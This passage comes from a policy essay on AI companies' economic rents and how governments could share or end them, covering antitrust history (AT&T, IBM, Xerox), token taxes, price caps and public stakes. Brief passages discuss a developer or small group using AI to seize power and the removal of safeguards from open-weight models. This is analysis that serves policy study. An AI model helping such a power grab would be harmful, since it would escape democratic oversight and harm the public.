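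A firm's political power would depend less on its profits than on what its AI controls. A company that had never earned any rents could be more dangerous if its AI ran an army than a very profitable one whose AI only handled insurance claims. The danger is greatest if armies give AI real authority over weapons and one developer stays well ahead. It is smaller if several groups have similar AI, or if outsiders can reliably test whom an AI obeys. A developer's staff can also refuse to help it take power, but they lose some of that leverage as AI takes over their work, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code.

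### What a state can do to a powerful firm

One reply is that governments have more power than any company. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists ways the state and the public can act against AI companies. The state can regulate them, tax them, bring antitrust cases, refuse to buy from them or nationalize them. The public can strike, buy elsewhere, sue or damage their reputation. People without jobs could not strike, and they would lose much of their power as customers as their incomes fell, so they would depend more on the state to act for them.

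Governments have often acted against firms that became too powerful. Britain's Post Office took over almost all of the country's telephones in 1912, and the American government ran Bell's network for a year from August 1918 before handing it back. Senator John Sherman compared monopolists to kings in 1890, the year Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act. But the courts took decades to end United Shoe Machinery's dominance. An AI company could gain much more power in that time, especially if its AI helped develop better AI.

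As AI companies succeed, people are already calling for public ownership of them. In June 2026 Sanders proposed that the government take half the shares of the largest ones, with voting rights that would let it block harmful decisions. President Trump also said he liked the idea of public stakes, telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). By October, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) was calling for a complete government takeover. The free-market R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution brings such demands. Most of the earlier ones failed, which is a good reason not to read much into the current ones.

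Some AI companies seem to welcome a public stake. Altman reportedly suggested that leading AI firms each give 5% of their shares to American public funds (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. At the price of its share sale, 5% of Anthropic would be worth about $70 billion. A government that owned this stake would lose money whenever it made Anthropic cut prices, so a small stake without control could make the state more dependent on the company.

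Full nationalization would remove the private owner's power, but it would give control of the AI to whoever runs the government. Citizens of the oil states didn't gain a say when their governments took over the wells. State ownership would reduce the risk of a small group ruling without anyone's cooperation only if courts, legislatures and voters could still control the state.

### How to tell which side is gaining

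Election results are a poor measure of whether AI profits have become political power, because an owner with real influence may not need to win elections. Stronger evidence would be Congress overriding state AI laws without replacing them, since companies could then say their spending had got them what they wanted. If lawmakers passed strict rules despite the spending, that would be better evidence than the midterm results that the money had failed to buy influence.

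A government would depend more on an AI developer the harder it was to switch to another. If moving an army or tax office to another developer's AI took years rather than weeks, the current developer could demand much more at each contract renewal. Another warning sign would be a large share of tax revenue coming from a few AI companies, particularly if those companies also won exemptions from the law.

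The best test of workers' leverage is a strike in a job that AI can mostly do. If the strike still stops the work, they have kept some leverage. If it only speeds up their replacement, they will have to rely on their votes, and the next test is whether governments keep paying for schools, health care and pensions for people whose work employers no longer need. Replacing soldiers and police matters most, because a government that needs few people to enforce its orders can more easily ignore an election.

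## What can governments do to end or share the rents?

A government can end an owner's rents by lowering the price of its technology, or it can leave the price alone and take a share of the profits. In the twentieth century the United States often tried to help competitors by making a dominant firm license its patents, a remedy called compulsory licensing. Most proposals from American politicians and AI companies in 2026 would take a share of the profits instead.

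### The AT&T order of 1956

In 1956 AT&T controlled 98% of American long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. Its telephone companies bought their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. The government had sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing firms. The Defense Department objected because it relied on Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, for military work, and the government and AT&T settled on a court order that left AT&T whole.

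The order made AT&T license its existing patents for free and later ones at reasonable rates, and it kept AT&T out of every business except telecommunications. The free licenses covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force, including those on the transistor, the electronic switch inside every computer chip.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measures the effect on later inventions by counting how often other companies cited 4,533 AT&T patents published before the lawsuit. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on. The paper compares the AT&T patents with about 70,000 others of the same age and technology that inventors had cited equally often before 1949.

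The two groups received citations at about the same rate until 1954. By 1955 companies could have known that free licences were coming, and over the next five years AT&T's patents received 17% more citations than the comparison predicted. Young, small companies and individual inventors increased their citations by 32%, and everyone else by 6%. Other companies also filed about 25% more patents in the narrow fields that contained a free AT&T patent than in similar fields without one.

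Almost none of the gains came in telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. AT&T's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a competitor with a free licence had few customers. A witness told Congress it was "rather a useless thing to be permitted to manufacture" without a market. The gains came mostly in fields such as electronics and measuring instruments, where AT&T held patents but sold nothing.

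Offering transistor licences to anyone and teaching engineers to make transistors seems to have done more to encourage work on the technology than later making the licences free. AT&T was afraid of looking like a monopolist during the antitrust lawsuit against it, so in 1952 it invited engineers from 40 companies to a nine-day course on making transistors. Thirty of the companies bought licences on standard terms, paying $25,000 in advance. Citations to the transistor patents rose from 1953, by about 52% overall, and didn't jump when the licences became free in 1956. The 52% may overstate the effect of the licences and lessons, since engineers might have rushed to build on the transistor anyway.

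### The IBM, Xerox and German chemical orders

The day after the AT&T order, IBM accepted one covering its punched-card machines, which businesses used for processing records before computers. The order required IBM to sell the machines as well as lease them, supply parts to independent repairers and license its patents. IBM still went on to dominate large computers. The government sued again in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982, when personal computers were already on sale.

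The Xerox order worked better. Xerox protected its plain-paper copiers with more than 2,000 patents, refused to license them and was the only seller throughout the 1960s, according to Mamrak (2023). The Federal Trade Commission, an American antitrust agency, filed a complaint in 1972. Under the 1975 settlement, each competitor got its first three licences free, and Xerox could charge at most 1.5% of the competitor's revenue for the rest, ProMarket reports. Mamrak found that patenting by other firms then rose most in the technologies the order opened. Japanese companies led the increase and developed smaller desktop copiers. They already had the skills to use the patents and, unlike AT&T's competitors, could reach customers without the incumbent's help.

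An earlier case of compulsory licensing followed the First World War, when the American government let American firms use patents it had taken from German owners. In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) used data on nearly 130,000 inventions to compare chemical fields with and without these licences, and found that American invention rose by 20% where the licences were available.

| Owner | Dominant since | Compulsory licensing | Delay |
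|---|---|---|---|
| German chemical firms | About the 1880s | About 1919, because of the war | About 35 years |
| AT&T | 1921, or 1880 counting its first patent monopoly | 1956 | 35 or 76 years |
| IBM (punched-card machines) | The mid-1930s at the latest | 1956 | At least 20 years |
| Xerox | About 1960 | 1975 | About 15 years |

Forcing AI developers to license their patents would do little to open up AI, because they rely mainly on secrecy. The nearest equivalent would be an order to hand over a model's parameters and training methods. But even the Xerox case took three years from complaint to settlement, while a leading AI model on the OpenRouter marketplace loses almost all its share of revenue within a year. An order would therefore have to cover future models, or longer-lasting advantages such as computing contracts and control of customers' records.

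### Antitrust action against AI companies

American antitrust law forbids a firm to win or keep a monopoly unfairly, but it doesn't forbid high prices. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said that a lawful monopolist may charge monopoly prices and warned that forcing firms to share their networks with competitors could discourage investment. An AI developer that became the sole owner of the technology by doing better research would not have broken American antitrust law. European law is stricter, because it also forbids a dominant firm to charge unfair prices.

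Courts can block mergers and exclusive contracts that help a firm become dominant. In September 2025, a federal judge in a case about Google's search monopoly barred the company from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini AI app and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would go further by making large companies separate their AI businesses from the rest, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. This would stop an owner from favoring its own products, as Western Electric's customers did. But Google can afford to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic partly because its other businesses make money. A separate Google AI company might struggle to raise as much,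 which could leave fewer leading developers.

### Capping prices and opening up models

A price cap is the most direct way to reduce rents, but the regulator has to know what the technology costs. If the cost of doing a job with AI halves every eight months, a cap set at today's cost of $6,000 would be eight times the cost two years later. A cap that fell automatically might fall too fast, and a developer that couldn't cover its costs would stop selling. Regulators avoided this problem with AT&T by letting it earn a fixed return on what it invested, but a firm under such a rule can earn more by investing more. A cap also has to cover both usage and access fees, since an owner can raise one when a regulator lowers the other. By late 2026 neither Congress nor the European Union (EU) had capped AI prices, and none of the companies had asked for a cap.

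An access rule would make the owner sell to everyone on the same terms, including its competitors. That would stop it from keeping its best model for its own insurance or software business. The terms matter, because when AT&T opened its long-distance lines to independent telephone companies, it set terms that made connection nearly worthless. An access rule also wouldn't stop the owner from charging everyone the same high price.

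The EU has gone furthest with access rules. Its Digital Markets Act of 2022 makes the largest platforms open some of their services to competitors, though its list of covered services doesn't name AI models. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers switch to a competitor. A similar rule for AI systems that learn a company's routines would weaken the lock-in that developers hope for. But some of this learning may sit in the model's parameters, where it is hard to separate from the developer's own work.

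OpenAI also argues for wider access to AI, which it said in an April 2026 policy paper should be as fundamental as literacy or electricity, according to The Decoder. A government could provide that access by buying subscriptions from OpenAI for more users.

A government can also pay for open-weight models, which limit what closed developers can charge for older capabilities. The White House endorsed such models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. A month later, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI to build open models for science. OpenAI spent that much about every sixteen hours in the third quarter of 2026. Public money on this scale can't produce a leading model, but it can help followers stay close behind.

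### Taxing AI

Virginia has the first tax in the United States on data centers' electricity use. Since July 2026 operators there have paid 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026). A data center drawing 100 megawatts around the clock would pay about $9.6 million a year. The tax expires in June 2028 and can't raise more than $600 million a year. Virginia kept its sales tax exemption for data center equipment. *Tax AI and Invest in People* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, calls for a national tax on data centers' energy use.

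The main rival proposal is a tax on tokens, which developers already count to bill their customers. Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill for one in 2026, according to TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*. Casar would also tax the computing power behind the tokens, so that companies couldn't avoid the tax by changing how they count tokens. Fortune (2026) reports that Bill Gates supports taxing tokens and robots, and that the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo said it would pay a 10% tax on its token use.

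Casar's best argument for a token tax is that it raises money even when AI companies make no profit. In the third quarter of 2026, a 10% tax on OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue would have raised $2.7 billion, while a tax on their profits would have raised little or nothing. Profit taxes also fall short in Jackson and Kanik's model, where taxing a sole owner's profits can't cover workers' losses until the AI is productive enough.

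Who ends up paying a token tax depends on competition and on how demand responds to price. Suppose the government charges $5,000 for each job that AI does. If many firms sell AI at its $6,000 cost, the price rises to $11,000 and customers pay the whole tax. If a sole owner already charges the most that firms will pay, say $52,000, it can't pass the tax on, so it keeps $47,000 and the tax comes out of its rents. But if demand responds strongly to price, as Lehr and Restrepo assume, a sole owner that normally charges 50% above cost would raise its price by $7,500, more than the tax itself.

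Defining what to tax is another problem. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asked, "What counts as one robot?" Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* adds that the goals of slowing AI and raising money conflict, because a tax that greatly reduced AI use would leave little to tax. Brookings, a research organization in Washington, prefers taxing AI services that people buy for themselves to taxing the equipment behind them, because equipment taxes discourage investment. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) also proposes collecting the tax at the point of sale, which would let a country tax a foreign owner whose profits it can't reach.

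### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

OpenAI's April paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund and payments to citizens, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). The company describes these ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), a longer plan published in June, ties each measure to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, it would give every American an investment account, funded partly with shares in AI companies. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits and support rules that slow the replacement of workers, as long as the rules applied to every firm. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the government might need taxes on tokens, computing or AI revenue, or a public fund that owned stakes in AI, but Anthropic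 says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for that case. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went a little further that month, saying governments might have to tax AI companies to pay for a universal basic income, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

Unemployment is a poor trigger for sharing rents. In the earlier example of a sole owner that replaces 10 million workers, every displaced worker finds another job, so unemployment doesn't change. But pay for all 40 million workers falls from $60,000 to $52,000, a total loss of $320 billion a year. Anthropic tells governments to watch wages and labor's share of income as well as unemployment, but it doesn't say what levels should trigger action. None of its proposals for sharing the gains addresses the price of AI. When Fortune asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic supported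 the AI taxes and public ownership plans then under discussion, neither company answered.

### Public ownership stakes

Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on the largest AI companies. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund. The company would pay no cash, but its existing shareholders' combined stake would fall from 100% to 50%. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and they would vote the public's shares.

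The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz proposed this kind of tax. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they point out that in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. That would cost about $350 billion a year. If the money came from company dividends, private shareholders, who would own the other half, would receive the same amount, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have no profits to distribute, so for now the fund would probably have to sell shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect it to do so regularly.

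A public stake would be worth more if one firm became the sole owner. In the example above, the owner earns $460 billion a year, and half of that would replace about 72% of the wages that workers lose. The 5% stake that Sam Altman reportedly suggested would replace about 7%. Either stake would leave the AI's price at $52,000 unless the public's representatives voted to lower it, which would also cut the fund's income.

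That conflict of interest is the strongest objection to public stakes. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi 2026) raises it about OpenAI's plan, and it applies more strongly to a 50% stake. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think a voluntary deal between the companies and the White House would be worse than a tax, because the companies could get weaker regulation in return and a later administration could cancel it. Sanders's commission, modeled on the Federal Reserve, would still have the same conflict of interest, although they argue it would be better protected from political pressure.

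By late 2026 Congress had enacted neither Sanders's bill nor Casar's.

### Would developers invest less?

Sharing rents can reduce investment when a project is risky. Suppose a developer can spend $10 billion on research that has a one in four chance of earning $60 billion. The expected income is $15 billion, so the project is worth trying. If the state takes half of any income and pays none of the costs, the expected income falls to $7.5 billion, and the developer drops the project. Sanders's tax would apply only once, but investors in the next AI company would have reason to expect another.

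A tax that lets a company deduct its investments at once falls mainly on rents. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, a company that invests $100 million saves $21 million in tax, so the investment costs it $79 million. If it gets back $110 million, it keeps $86.9 million after tax, the same 10% return it would have earned without the tax. Since July 2025 American law has let companies deduct most equipment and domestic research this way. A developer with losses has to wait to use the deductions, which makes them less valuable. By contrast, a company owes a token tax whether or not its investment has paid off.

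The historical evidence on investment is more reassuring than the theory. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that invention in Germany rose by 28% in the fields where the United States had licensed German patents to American firms. AT&T kept up its research after the 1956 order, though it shifted that research toward telephones, the only business the order left it. Bell Labs grew from 10,000 people in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960. But AT&T's regulated return gave it little reason to cut research, and Watzinger and colleagues doubt that other firms would react the same way.

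AI developers are more like the risky project above than like AT&T, because they need investors to cover years of losses. A small tax on their rents would probably have little effect on investment, but a rule requiring them to give away each new model on the day of its release might leave nobody willing to fund the next one.

### Safety and the number of developers

One argument for having few developers is that a dangerous model is easier to control when only a few companies have it. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't withdraw them, and anyone can remove the model's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also monitor each other and agree to slow down, which thousands of companies probably couldn't do. Spreading models widely could therefore lower rents but also make it easier to misuse AI, for example to design a biological weapon.

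Delaying the release of open-weight models would reduce that danger, but it would be expensive for customers. In the earlier example, costs halve every eight months and the leader does a $60,000 job for $6,000. The table extends that example to longer delays, assuming that open-weight models are the leader's only competition.

| How far open-weight models trail | Competitors' cost per job | Leader's share of the saving |
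|---|---|---|
| Six months | $10,100 | 8% |
| One year | $17,000 | 20% |
| Two years | $48,000 | 78% |

A safety rule that held back open-weight models for two years would give the leading developer a near-monopoly, unless a second closed developer had similar ability and the two didn't agree on prices. So a government that restricts open-weight models for safety has a much stronger reason to police the few developers that remain.

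Safety is also a reason not to let one developer get far ahead. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar most fear that a small group could seize power when a single developer has far better AI than anyone else. An access rule is a possible compromise. The developer would keep the parameters on its own servers and could cut off a customer who was trying to build a weapon, but it couldn't refuse a customer merely for competing with it. Somebody outside the company would have to check its reasons for refusing customers, because it could use safety as an excuse to exclude competitors.

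### The case for leaving the law alone

Opponents of new rules can point out that there are hardly any rents to share yet. OpenAI and Anthropic are losing money, at least three companies sell similar models, and the price of a given ability keeps falling. Antitrust law, the corporate income tax and sales taxes already apply to AI companies. New rules could also strengthen the largest firms. The 1911 order against General Electric increased its share of the lamp market, and costly regulation could protect the largest AI developers from smaller competitors.

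A remedy can succeed even when the case behind it was mistaken. The antitrust lawyer Willard Tom, quoted in Gilbert (2019), thought that the officials who brought the Xerox complaint were largely wrong but that the remedy did good, because Xerox's patents could have kept competitors out "not for seventeen years, but forever".

Existing law is probably enough to keep prices down while several developers compete. It is much less reliable if one pulls ahead, because American law allows a monopoly won by better research and the antitrust remedies above took at least 15 years to arrive. A government that waited for proof would also face an owner with far more money to spend on lawyers and elections. Rules that help customers switch developers do little harm if the market stays competitive, and they would be harder to introduce once customers were locked in. Price caps and 50% stakes would do much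 more harm if the rents never appeared.
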